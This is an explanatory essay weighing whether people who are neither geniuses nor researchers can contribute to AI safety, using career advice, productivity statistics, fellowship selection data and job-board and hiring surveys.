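# Can people who are neither geniuses nor researchers contribute to AI safety?

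## The claim and who makes it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, in the worst case human extinction. Several of the educators and advisers whom newcomers meet first say that the field needs managers, writers, event organisers, engineers of ordinary ability and volunteers with a few free evenings, as well as the brilliant mathematicians and programmers many people assume it is limited to. Others in the field doubt that this is true, or doubt that saying it does any good.

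### What the work consists of

Technical research is the best-known part of AI safety. AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site for newcomers written by volunteers, describes the central problem of this research, alignment, as getting AI systems to act in line with human values and goals, and to keep doing so as they become more capable. Researchers propose methods and test them. Engineers build the software and run the experiments, and on many teams the same person does both. They work at nonprofits, at universities, on their own, or on safety teams at the companies that build the models.

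Policy work, which people in the field usually call AI governance, covers laws, company practices and international agreements, and attracts people with backgrounds in law, economics and political science. Communications and advocacy overlap with it. *AI safety advocacy*, a profile by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues for such work on the grounds that papers do not guarantee that the right people will act. Advocates try to prompt action by building relationships with decision makers, backing or opposing particular policies, organising grassroots movements or raising public awareness.

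Operations is the work that keeps an organisation running, such as hiring, budgets, offices, IT, travel and events. Research managers and executive assistants to researchers do related jobs. AISafety.info says that around half of a research organisation's staff do non-research work, but cites no source. Field-building means bringing people into AI safety, training them and connecting them to jobs and funding. AISafety.info counts grantmaking as part of it. According to the site, donors are ready to give millions, but too few people can vet the proposals. It adds that a proposal picked at random has little expected impact, so someone who can identify the promising ones may matter a good deal.

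### Four versions of the claim

When people say that you need not be a genius or a researcher to contribute to all this, they may mean any of four things:

1. Non-research jobs in AI safety are valuable.
2. Research and engineering do not require genius.
3. Non-research skills are now scarcer than research skills.
4. Anyone can help, even in spare time.

The question is confusing partly because "not a genius" and "not a researcher" describe different people. For example, a chief operating officer can be brilliant without doing research, and a competent engineer who runs other people's experiments can be part of a research team without being a genius.

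People also tend to use evidence for one version of the claim to argue for another. If half the staff of research organisations do non-research work, those organisations find the work worth paying for, which supports the claim that the jobs are valuable but doesn't show whether they are hard to fill. A shortage of experienced operations directors would support the claim that non-research skills are the scarcer ones, but it would count against the claim that anyone can help, since the shortage would exist because few people can do the job. A volunteer who corrects a website on Sunday afternoons may well do some good, but that isn't evidence about a job-seeker's chances of being hired.

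### Jobs outside research

80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* (2026) states most plainly that non-technical jobs matter. Its author, Avital, was a writer and researcher who liked talking to people. When she first read about AI safety, she concluded that the field wanted only technical talent and money. She expected to have neither, so she went to graduate school in medieval history. Later, as she got to know people in the field, she saw that technical organisations also hire staff, run events, raise money and explain their ideas to outsiders, none of which "requires linear algebra".

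She also says that some people she has met moved from technical roles to communications, policy, field-building or operations because they think the field needs those more at the moment. Her evidence here for the claim about scarcity is the judgement of an unstated number of acquaintances. They have done both kinds of work, so they can compare them better than most, but people who have switched are also the most likely to think switching wise. The organisation also encourages some people to do research: 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* suggests that technical research may be the highest-impact career open to someone suited to it.

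Avital's advice is conditional on readers learning what is happening with AI and what the risks are, and showing employers their skills through a reworked CV, a personal website, testimonials or a few published posts. To identify those skills, she suggests asking what most people seem "confusingly bad at".

*How can I do organizational or operations work around AI alignment?*, written by AISafety.info's volunteers, says operations staff are in demand because their skills are useful almost everywhere, so many people who would do the job well are busy with something else. It says operations work is valuable because it amplifies the efforts of others. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* applies the same reasoning to a more senior job, crediting a chief operating officer with multiplying the output of a whole organisation.

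The site's writers rank "high agency", the drive to work out what needs doing and then do it, above other traits. To test for it, they suggest that a beginner organise something small, such as a reading group or a meetup, or something middling, such as a retreat, and find out quickly whether she enjoys it and does it well. They say she should then secure funding or savings to live on and start doing things, without assuming that an obviously valuable project must already exist. This opens the field to people without research skills, but hardly to everyone, since plenty of good employees would rather be told what needs doing.

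People who are neither geniuses nor researchers may find *Operations in AI Safety* encouraging. This first-hand account, written after a year in the work, lists the top skills as prioritisation, consistency, delivering good work and following through on every task. It says people can learn these skills by organising things, inside AI safety or outside it. *AGI safety career advice* presents safety as one way to have a large impact, whether through research and engineering, operations and field-building, or politics. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a human's.

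### Research without genius

AISafety.info describes alignment as a complex problem that demands "significant intellectual talent". It also says that readers might suit alignment research if they have a quantitative background, enjoy programming, or are good at breaking problems down and testing solutions with attention to detail. Any large engineering faculty graduates people who fit the second description every year.

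80,000 Hours describes the field as very young, with promising research directions still appearing, which should leave beginners more room than an old discipline would. Someone asked one of its advisers about people who are smart but not the next von Neumann or Einstein, and who might go a year or more without producing anything valuable. The adviser replied that some people obsess too much about intelligence and massively undervalue conscientiousness and getting things done.

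This adviser then proposed a sequence of practical tests, starting with reading existing technical research. People who like the research could try to replicate some papers, and those who enjoy that too could apply to organisations or short training courses. For people whose applications fail, the adviser recommended building skills in a PhD programme or an industry job rather than through unstructured study alone. The adviser suggested that people who try all of this without making valuable progress consider governance, support jobs, earning money to donate, or another cause.

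The adviser denies that research takes genius but does not promise that diligent people will succeed at it. The adviser presents support jobs as something to try after research has not worked out, which is hard to reconcile with Avital's account of people leaving technical roles because they are needed more elsewhere. It is also doubtful career advice, since someone who fails to replicate papers will not necessarily be a good operations manager.

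### Communication, and the case of Rob Miles

Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, originally set out to be a researcher. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* that he became interested in AI as an undergraduate, decided that its safety was the most important problem he could work on, and began a PhD because he thought solving the problem meant being a researcher. Meanwhile, his AI safety videos on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, did very well. He left the PhD and later started his own channel. So many Computerphile viewers followed him that he remembers having a thousand subscribers before he had a thousand views. By November 2023, the channel had 145,000 subscribers and its top video had about 600,000 views, according to Pour in *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*.

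Miles recognised his talent by much the same test that Avital recommends. Someone had told him that being good at something feels like everyone else being inexplicably bad at it, and he noticed how often people explained technical ideas badly.

Miles's career is decent evidence that work outside research can be valuable, but poor evidence that anyone can help. Pour credits him with educating thousands of people, many of whom now work in advocacy, policy or technical research, though nobody can say how many would have entered the field anyway. Miles had a computer science degree, part of a PhD in AI and long practice at answering strangers' technical questions on Reddit. He also holds himself to a standard that would rule out most people who might make videos. He told Spencer Greenberg (2021), in *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*, that he wants each video to be the best on its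 subject, and that he sees no reason to make one if he would send a curious friend to somebody else's. As a result, his output is slow and irregular, and he sometimes throws away a half-made video. He can afford this because Patreon supporters and a grant pay for the work, and he takes no income from YouTube.

AISafety.info's *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?* adopts his rule but relaxes it for some formats. A video should be the best on its topic, at least in some way or for some audience. A podcast need only be quite good, and the standard for a talk is lower still. The article keeps a minimum standard because low-quality outreach can do net harm by leaving people more misinformed than before, and it says outright that some people "really shouldn't be working on this".

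They also suspect that the field has been too cautious, because the wider public has now heard of the risks and a clumsy newcomer can no longer spoil the first impression. They advise newcomers to begin with low-profile projects, ask trusted people for criticism, and move to more visible work if those projects go well. They see a particular opening for material in languages such as Chinese and Russian, where fluent speakers who understand the subject well have an advantage over most English-speaking researchers.

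Miles's video *AI Safety Career Advice! (And So Can You!)* encourages viewers to go into technical safety work and, by Shapira's description, mentions the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies. Shapira objected that most safety-minded people would do better to stay outside such companies and press for a halt. Miles answered that most people cannot get jobs there anyway, so those who can might as well take them. He was in effect conceding that the most prominent research jobs are out of reach for most of his audience. Earlier, when discussing protest, he had said that "there should just be more people doing more different things", but he did not say how much those things would achieve.

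### Help in spare time

AISafety.info's *What are some simple things I can do to contribute to AI safety?* is for people who cannot make major changes to their lives. They can take a course, read a book, join a local group or an online community, and write thoughtful comments in discussions of the subject. They can also donate, write to local politicians, join a protest group such as Pause AI, or help edit the site itself. Many of these are ways to learn about the problem, which the article presents as a foundation for helping later. AISafety.info's *How can I contribute to AI safety as a volunteer?* adds that volunteers need both the time and the motivation to finish what they commit to.

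In *AISafety.info “How can I help?” FAQ*, Seehrich and a co-author explain that the site's career and volunteering advice was created because AI risk had been in the news and newcomers were overwhelming the existing sources of guidance. They say a set of branching questions and answers could serve more of these newcomers than advisers could.

Volunteer work of this kind can still be held to a standard, as it was in Miles's own community. In 2021 it consisted of about a hundred of his Patreon supporters on a chat server. A bot called Stampy collected the questions that viewers left under his videos and posted them there for members to discuss. Any member could draft an answer, but the bot published it on YouTube only once enough members had put a stamp of approval on it, so a weak draft served only as practice for its writer. Stamps counted for more when they came from members whose own answers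 had earned many stamps. Because each member's score depended on the others', a program calculated them by solving a system of linear equations, with Miles's score set to one so that his judgement anchored the rest. He told Greenberg that this let people of varying expertise take part while giving him some assurance about replies that went out semi-officially under his name.

Volunteers on that server now help write AISafety.info. One of them, Mateusz Bagiński, recounts on the site's volunteering page that he had some software engineering skills, wanted to reduce the risk, and joined the team in September 2022.

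Writers on the field's discussion forums extend the invitation to more people. One, arguing for "all skillsets", says the field needs as many geniuses as it can get, but that they would struggle without people to found organisations, run retreats, design websites, do taxes, advise on visas and clean office floors. Another says that contributing takes less than people think, because a member of the community who listens well, gives useful feedback and helps colleagues cope with a frightening subject is already contributing, especially while mentors are scarce. A third lists ways for "average people" to help, including running simple tests on AI models, summarising research, giving money and protesting. That writer accepts that top contributors achieve far more than the rest, but argues that an average person's contribution could still be large in absolute terms because the problem is so important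 and so few people work on it.

The claim in these posts is weaker than their slogans suggest. The "average" person on the third writer's list is the typical reader of a forum devoted to long arguments about reasoning and AI, and the writer who calls the bar low admits that people below some level of intelligence will struggle to be net contributors. The example of cleaning the office floor shows that the work is necessary, but not that someone who cares about AI safety should do it, since an organisation can hire a cleaner as any other office does.

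Some people oppose recruiting broadly for AI safety because they think a few exceptional researchers produce most of the field's value, so finding one more of them is worth more than recruiting a crowd. They want the field to spend its recruiting and mentoring time looking for such researchers.

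## If a few researchers produce most of the value, what can others add?

The case for searching for exceptional researchers depends both on unequal output and on recruiters being able to recognise such people before they have produced much. One researcher wrote on a forum that he used to think AI safety's pioneers had been lucky to see the problem so early. Once he decided that they had been good rather than lucky, he lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people and hoping some would do well.

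### How unequal research is

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total. The usual example is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. It tends to arise when output is the product of many independent factors, such as intelligence, effort and taste in problems. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, determines how unequal output is. The top slice produces Φ(σ − z) of the total, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point on the standard bell curve where the slice begins (1.28 for the top 10%, 2.33 for the top 1%).

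When sigma is 1, the top 10% produce about 39% of the total and the top 1% about 9%. When sigma is 2, those shares rise to 76% and 37%. The average member of the top 10% produces about six times as much as the average person in the other 90% when sigma is 1, and about 29 times as much when sigma is 2. So a field can be called "heavy-tailed" whether the other 90% produce about 61% of the total or about 24%.

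Daniel and Todd (2021), in *How much does performance differ between people?*, collected figures of this kind for many occupations. Benjamin Todd is a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Some of their figures appear here beside the two lognormal cases:

| | Top 10% produce | Top 1% produce |
|---|---|---|
| Equity of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator | – | over 80% |
| Lognormal, sigma 2 | 76% | 37% |
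| Citations of papers in *Nature*, among well-cited scientists | 51% | 26% |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 39% | 9% |
| Career citations of scientists with long careers | 34% | 7% |
| Career papers of the same scientists | 24% | 4% |
| Output of cooks and similar workers (recalculated) | 16% | 2% |

The last row differs from the review's figures of 31% and 3.7%, which look like a mistake. Daniel and Todd assume that output in ordinary jobs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 32% of the average, which implies almost exactly half the shares they report. Output in these jobs is therefore more equal than the review's figures imply, and the difference from research is larger.

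Even so, career citations correspond to a sigma of about 0.87, slightly less unequal than the first lognormal case. Citations may exaggerate differences in quality, since researchers tend to cite papers that are already widely cited. But the sample contains only scientists who published steadily for decades, and it would be more unequal if it included those who wrote one paper and left.

In the forum discussion of *How much does performance differ between people?*, one commenter warned that multiplying several factors together does not necessarily produce great inequality. If two factors each vary about as much as IQ scores do, the top 1% produce only 1.6% of the total. Another commenter doubted that a scientist with a thousand more citations is worth a thousand times the funding, because the best person often builds on work that somebody slightly less good would have done.

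The evidence for AI safety itself is thinner. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and the links between the two depended on a handful of authors. Removing even a few of those authors from the network left the fields much further apart. A few people therefore contribute disproportionately to connecting the fields, but well-connected authors don't necessarily do the best research.

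### Whether recruiters can spot the best people

Knowing that a few people produced most of the value in the past doesn't help a recruiter much if the recruiter can't predict who will produce the most in future. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd gives the example of a lottery, where winnings are extremely unequal but no ticket is a better bet than any other before the draw.

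Daniel and Todd's best evidence that success in science isn't just luck comes from a 2016 analysis by Sinatra and colleagues of 2,887 physicists with long careers. Sinatra and colleagues modeled a paper's citations as the product of an ability factor that stays constant for each scientist and a luck factor that they drew at random for each paper. Luck mostly determines how many citations a single paper gets, but it averages out over a career, so differences in total citations come mainly from ability. But ability is spread much less unequally than citations, and the top 10% of scientists have only 21% of the total ability.

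The resulting forecasts were better than chance but slow and unreliable. Estimates of ability from early papers picked out future Nobel laureates better than total citations did. But among physicists who went on to write more than seventy papers, forecasts of a standard citation score based on their first twenty were off by more than two standard deviations for about 40%. The method also counts citations ten years after publication, so a forecast based on someone's first six years of work takes sixteen years to make. A fellowship choosing among recent graduates has no comparable record to judge them by.

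AI safety research may have an early predictor of success, as mathematics does in Olympiad scores. Among contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, each extra point out of 42 is associated with 4.5% more citations later, and a ten-point gap with about 55% more. Daniel and Todd still guess that predictable, heavy-tailed performance is widespread in complex work whose results can scale, though their review made them slightly less confident of this, and they think the common arguments for it are often too hasty.

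MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, has tested how well it selects applicants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers. For three earlier cohorts, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared application data with mentors' later ratings. The data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, and no single feature predicted well in all three cohorts. MATS concluded that it could hope to screen out people unlikely to succeed, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth was "largely guesswork". A separate MATS summary (2026) found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but was almost unrelated to their later mentor ratings.

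These results probably understate what selectors can do, since only people who had already cleared a high bar received ratings. A ten-point scale also cannot show that one fellow was worth fifty others. However, each regression covered only 55 to 67 fellows, and MATS fitted it to the same data it was explaining, which makes the fit look better than it is. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* has the same weakness. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, its models ranked the one who published higher about three times in four.

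Suppose selectors could predict a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of output. With sigma at 1, the top-ranked tenth of applicants would produce 22% of the total, compared with 39% for the tenth who turned out best. With sigma at 2, the figures would be 39% and 76%. Careful selection would still help a lot, since the chosen people would produce two to four times the average, but much of the value would come from people the selectors had passed over.

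Evidence from other fields is mixed on how well selectors can predict success. According to a commenter on Daniel and Todd's post, 55% of the inventions that a Canadian rating service rated highest succeeded commercially, while none of those it rated lowest did. But Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that applicants' records did not predict whether graduates of American physician-scientist programmes ended up in workplaces suited to research.

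To be useful, a search must also bring in people who would not have joined anyway. One forum commenter who favours concentrating on the best says that nobody they most admire in the field needed outreach to join. If so, a bigger search would have added none of those people. Another commenter counts about a dozen people who attended one college between 2017 and 2020 and now work full-time in AI safety, many more than from the university's other colleges. They seem more likely to have joined because friends influenced them than because they had a rare ability to see the problem.

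### The multiplier reply

The usual reply is that support staff multiply researchers' output. Drawing on MATS's interviews with AI safety organisations, yams, Jones and colleagues call people with the soft skills to do this "Amplifiers".

Suppose ten researchers produce 100 units of value a year. One of them produces 40, and the other nine produce about 6.7 each. An operations manager who frees 10% of everyone's time for research would add 10 units, while another researcher like the nine would add 6.7. The two hires would add the same amount if the manager freed 6.7% of everyone's time.

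This assumes that output rises in proportion to research time, that the researchers spend the freed hours on research, and that the two hires cost the same and take up equally little of their colleagues' time. It also assumes that software can't do the manager's job more cheaply. Ten per cent of ten 40-hour weeks is 40 hours, so the manager has to save an hour for every hour worked. That is demanding but possible, because an experienced person can sort out a visa much faster than a researcher who has never done it. If the researchers have to chase the manager, the savings may not reach the 27 hours needed to break even. And if the researchers are short of good ideas rather than time, taking over their administrative work won't help them much.

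Unequal output strengthens the case for this manager if she can choose whom to help. The star produces six times as much per hour as anyone else on the team. If she saves the star 10 hours a week and the other nine researchers 30 hours between them, the team gains 10 units from the star and 5 from the rest, for a total of 15. On a team of ten equals, the same 40 hours would add 10 units however she divided them, as would another researcher.

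People who favor searching for stars will object that a new researcher might be one, so the manager should not be compared with a typical researcher. If each new researcher has a one in ten chance of being a star, the same proportion as on the existing team, the expected gain from hiring one is 10 units, equal to the gain from the manager who helps everyone equally. If recruiters can raise the chance to one in five, the expected gain is 13.3 units. The manager who concentrates on the star still adds more, but a second manager would add less than the first because the easiest hours to save would already be gone. The better hire therefore depends on how well recruiters can identify stars and how much support the team already has.

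There is a little direct evidence that support staff help. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 13 of the 123 who responded said one-to-one support from the program's staff had helped them. More named research skills (32) or a mentor's reference (21). Alumni chose whether to answer, and the survey did not measure how much more research anyone did as a result.

### Unequal output outside research

A few people may produce much of the value in non-research work too. Daniel and Todd report that output varies more in more complex jobs. Its standard deviation is 19% of the average for jobs such as delivering mail and 48% for jobs such as medicine. Todd's summary also links wider variation to autonomy, results that can scale without limit, and success that breeds more success. Founding an organisation has most of these features, while running a payroll has few.

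In some support work, people's results are unequal for a different reason. Todd describes tasks in which every step has to go right, known as "o-ring" production after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Someone who gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time will complete the whole task 36% of the time. At 99% a step, that rises to 82%. Organising a conference is roughly this kind of task, and doing it well takes reliability rather than brilliance.

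Video resembles research more closely, since a recording costs the same to make whether a thousand people watch it or a million. In *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to measure the cost-effectiveness of AI safety YouTubers. They multiplied each channel's views by the length of the videos and the share that people watched. They then multiplied the result by their own judgements of how valuable the audience was, how well the videos conveyed their message, and how far they agreed with that message. Finally, they divided by the cost, including a market salary for creators who worked unpaid.

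Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar. A dollar would buy about 10 minutes if spent paying people the average world wage to watch, and about 24 if spent on a Super Bowl advertisement, after adjusting for its richer audience.

These results depend heavily on the judgements. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Rob Miles's channel cost $1 million over ten years and drew 31.6 million viewer minutes, or about 32 minutes a dollar. They then gave his audience a weight of 12, where a random person counts as 1. One reason was that about fifty people who were asked to name AI safety YouTubers all named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Abramovitch met most of the fifty at a San Francisco workspace or a regular social evening. Michaël Trazzi, a video maker whose own channels were on the list, replied that Miles came to mind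 first because he had been making such videos the longest.

Trazzi also found that the study had undercounted his TikTok minutes by a factor of about ten. The corrected count, with a cost that Abramovitch accepted, gave 160 minutes per dollar instead of 18. Trazzi and Abramovitch still disagreed by a factor of ten about how much those minutes were worth.

Trazzi argued in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) that viewer minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A small channel, Siliconversations, made a video devoted to getting viewers to email their political representatives, and viewers sent more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A collaboration by a larger channel, Rational Animations, got 1.4 million views, but people involved told Trazzi that it led to many fewer emails. Counting emails is also an imperfect measure, because representatives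 can ignore them, and Trazzi conceded that it would miss a viewer who changes career years later.

Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge that they calculated averages rather than what another dollar would achieve, a difference that matters to anyone thinking of starting a channel. Mox, the workspace where Abramovitch found many of his respondents, advertises a paid fellowship for twenty new creators by citing a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. If success on YouTube is as unequal as in publishing, most of the twenty will do worse than the average, and a few may do far better.

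### Does research take genius?

Research output could be very unequal even if none of the researchers were geniuses. The field could also need geniuses whom nobody knows how to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked on AI alignment for over twenty years, comes close to this second view. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that funders cannot pay recognised geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work.

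Yudkowsky argues that such people earned their reputations in fields where it quickly becomes clear which results are good, and might do less well without that feedback. They also chose fields where others could see their talent, even if humanity needed them elsewhere. Most of them probably also lack the particular abilities that alignment requires, because those abilities are rare. He adds that they could not tell good alignment work from bad, and neither could the funders without him there to judge it. He concedes that very talented people, especially if they are in their twenties, interested and well read in the subject, have a better chance than "a random bloke off the street".

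Yudkowsky would therefore agree that very few people can do the essential work, but he would not agree that recruiters can identify them. He has slightly more hope for large prizes, promised in advance and paid after someone has produced good work, than for trying to predict who will produce it. But someone would still have to recognise the good work, and he thinks the field cannot do that.

Some researchers believe that people below a certain threshold of ability make no real progress on alignment. One argues that this threshold is higher than for building advanced AI, because it is much harder to tell whether an alignment idea is working. He considers himself very clever but says he is still not clever enough to get properly started. Another replied that Newton and Maxwell probably needed more intelligence than the people who helped invent steam engines and rockets, but that the machines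 were harder for society to produce because they took more hours and more frustration. The first researcher agreed, and guessed that alignment requires both exceptional intelligence and many hours of frustrating work. If so, the field needs many people of lesser ability, even if part of the work is beyond them. And if a threshold exists, another researcher below it adds nothing, so the case for being a good assistant to someone above it is even stronger.

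People also disagree about who should attempt research. One writer in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, described a split between people who want a handful of "super-geniuses" and people at organisations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic who have plenty of work for "mere geniuses", including engineering experiments and labelling data. The writer urged most people early in their careers to try technical research for a few months, but suggested that anyone who had studied reasonably hard for the SAT mathematics test and scored below 700, about the 90th percentile, should probably skip it. In May 2023 the writer withdrew the general advice after coming to see governance as more tractable than before and alignment as less tractable, and now recommends research mainly to people with exceptional talent for it.

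Others object to the word "genius" itself. One forum writer points out that recruiters rarely say what they mean by it, and may mistake nerves or an unfamiliar way of talking for a lack of genius. Stereotypes that associate brilliance with men can also distort their judgement. The writer recalls several little-known contributors to atomic theory whose ideas, some of them wrong, helped Niels Bohr develop his own. When a reader asked for examples of valuable AI safety research by people who were far from geniuses, the writer declined to name any because the judgement would be subjective, so the argument has no example from AI safety.

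General brilliance does predict success in some research. Daniel and Todd cite a finding that Olympiad gold medallists are about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best programmes. But a judge can mark Olympiad answers the same afternoon, which is Yudkowsky's point about feedback. In ordinary jobs the link is weaker. Reviewers working from broadly the same data have estimated the correlation between mental ability and performance at 0.51 and at 0.22.

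AI safety mentors look for different strengths. When MATS analysed how mentors ranked applicants, it found that mentors who study the inner workings of models gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors working on ways to supervise and contain AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

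## What employers say they lack and what jobs they advertise

Writers on the field's "talent gap" often conflate how many jobs there are, how hard they are to fill, and how much the people in them achieve. Job postings give some idea of the number of jobs, and employer surveys give some idea of which ones stay empty. There is very little evidence on how much the work achieves, and an unfilled job may matter less than one with a hundred good applicants.

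### The jobs on the board

80,000 Hours tags each posting on its job board with the main skills the job calls for. One analyst counted the tags on 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026. The shares add up to more than 100% because many jobs have more than one tag. A dash means the analyst gave no figure.

| Skill | All postings (3,654) | AI companies (645) | Leadership jobs (349) |
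|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% (perhaps 15%) | 7% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | – | 52% |
| Strategy (since mid-2024) | 12% | 8% | 27% |
| Outreach | 7% | – | – |

The operations figure is uncertain because the board tagged strategy jobs as operations until mid-2024, when it added a strategy tag. If the ratio of strategy to operations jobs was the same before then as afterwards, the true operations share is about 15%.

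Most postings (57%) did not list research as a main skill, but many of those still required technical training. Nearly half the postings at AI companies listed information security, which means protecting models and computer systems from theft and attack. Of the 890 policy postings, 414 were also tagged as research. Outreach was rare overall but appeared in 21% of postings at nonprofits.

The analyst identified leadership jobs by words such as "Chief", "Head" or "Director" in the title. Few of these jobs had a research tag, but the board tags only the most important skills, so a director may still need to understand research. Advertisements also don't show who gets the job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of about three years of published material on hiring, guesses that many leaders of AI safety nonprofits are or were researchers.

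The board leaves out jobs that 80,000 Hours does not consider high-impact and jobs that employers fill privately. Senior jobs are probably the most underrepresented. Even so, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), an anonymous tally of 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, found that 46% had explicitly senior titles and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. A job counted as early-career if its title included a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if the employer asked for at most two years' experience. Six per cent is about four jobs, so a single new internship scheme could have changed the result.

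### The jobs employers struggle to fill

Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reported that they had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens with AI context. Employers use "context" to mean knowledge of the field's aims, arguments, organisations and disputes. Barnes did not say how many respondents named each kind of person. He found the answers encouraging for newcomers because one to three years of policy experience seemed to be plenty for policy jobs.

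80,000 Hours has since made a stronger claim in *Scaling organisations making AI go well*. It cites two surveys, its own and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations. If its own survey is the one Barnes described, chief of staff is the only one of these jobs on his published list. 80,000 Hours does not name the grantmaker, which does not appear to have published its survey, so outsiders cannot check whom it surveyed or what it asked.

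The most widely repeated figures come from the organisers of a three-month residency for generalists, the field's term for people who run programmes, operations, hiring and organisations. They announced it in April 2026, after two years of running training programmes and talking with about 30 senior leaders. They estimated that about twenty research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while seven fellowships for other kinds of work would train about 300. They also wrote that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while many other jobs get hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements.

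The organisers also estimated that a few thousand people in the field do research and a few hundred do other work, so the two groups are training newcomers at roughly similar rates for their size. The total for research trainees probably counts some people twice, because it includes several fellowships that people commonly take one after another. But most of the 300 people training for other work are preparing for journalism, politics, entrepreneurship or organising student groups. The organisers estimated that only five to ten field-building generalists a year are hired through the existing programmes.

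The comparison of applicants is also uneven. It rests on the organisers' own experience and on anecdotes from unnamed employers. Its non-research jobs were mainly ones that required more context than an introductory course provides, which left out many of the jobs an outsider could most easily do. To explain why some jobs need more context than others, the organisers divide operations into hard ops and soft ops. Hard ops is specialist support such as finance, law and HR, which an experienced professional can usually do without knowing much about AI safety. Soft ops includes programme and talent management, where people have to judge which projects would help the field.

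An accountant or lawyer from outside may therefore have a better chance at any given opening, but there are few openings for either. Only 43 of the 3,654 postings called for finance skills and 44 for legal skills, and 27 of those 44 also called for policy skills.

A smaller study in 2026 gave more mixed results. Its two authors contacted about twenty organisations and based their findings on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. Most participants worked in field-building or governance. Someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half the jobs they handled were related to operations. But a leader at a small, established research organisation said that finding operations staff was not among its main problems, because it had filled its last operations vacancy through a referral. An employer who can hire through referrals may not notice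 a shortage in the wider field.

Employers in this study also disagreed about what makes an applicant qualified. Some cared most about commitment to the mission. Others cared most about professional skill and thought that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries had already shown some commitment. One employer could therefore find five good candidates in the same pile of applications where another would find twenty.

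Most of the people reporting a shortage of generalists have some stake in it. The residency's organisers were recruiting for it in the same post. Kairos, one of the two organisations behind it, has raised $50 million for talent programmes and is itself hiring operations staff. 80,000 Hours invites experienced managers who read its review to apply for its career advice. Generalists who were trying to enter the field wrote the smaller study, and they acknowledge that this makes them more likely to see a gap. These people also talk to many employers, so they may well be right, but their reports are weaker evidence than a hiring record would be.

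What employers offer also affects how hard it is to hire. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that experienced managers can often earn more elsewhere and that operations work gets less acclaim than research. One expert told it that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer people wanted the job. Higher pay or status might fill some of these vacancies without a new training scheme. The main argument that filling them would do more good than hiring researchers is that support staff multiply other people's output. The residency's organisers explicitly declined to claim that generalists have more impact.

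### Senior researchers or senior managers?

In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They said the field lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so even organisations with money to spend turn promising juniors away. They hire people who can work with little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues.

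This can be true even when dozens of qualified people apply for each research job. If an organisation's only supervisor has time for two juniors, it may have to turn down other capable applicants. More fellowships for beginners would increase the number of applicants.

The MATS findings are impressions from interviews, not counts, and few of the interviews concerned governance. The people interviewed about governance wanted candidates who understood policy and had worked in government, which fits Barnes's survey. No published study compares how hard the same employers find it to hire senior researchers and senior managers. The evidence that non-research skills are scarcer than research skills is therefore fairly good for junior researchers but poor for senior ones.

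Some of the disagreement is about job titles. A research manager sets goals with researchers, keeps projects on track, reviews drafts and helps people who are stuck. MATS's interviewees wanted senior researchers to do much of the same work. *Talent Constraints* says research managers are particularly hard to find and need not be great researchers themselves. A competent researcher who enjoys managing people could help with both shortages.

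Employers of every kind seem to want people who need little supervision. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes organizations looking for people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, says that either years of experience or a few impressive projects can provide the necessary track record. People who are neither geniuses nor highly experienced could therefore still be hired, but they would need to have completed such projects first.

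### How long it takes to learn the context

Employers find it hardest to hire experienced managers who also know AI safety well. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who led operations while a start-up or nonprofit grew from a handful of people to thirty. *Talent Constraints* reports that organisations usually choose between junior candidates who share the mission and senior candidates who don't. Many organisations choose the juniors and promote them. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy.

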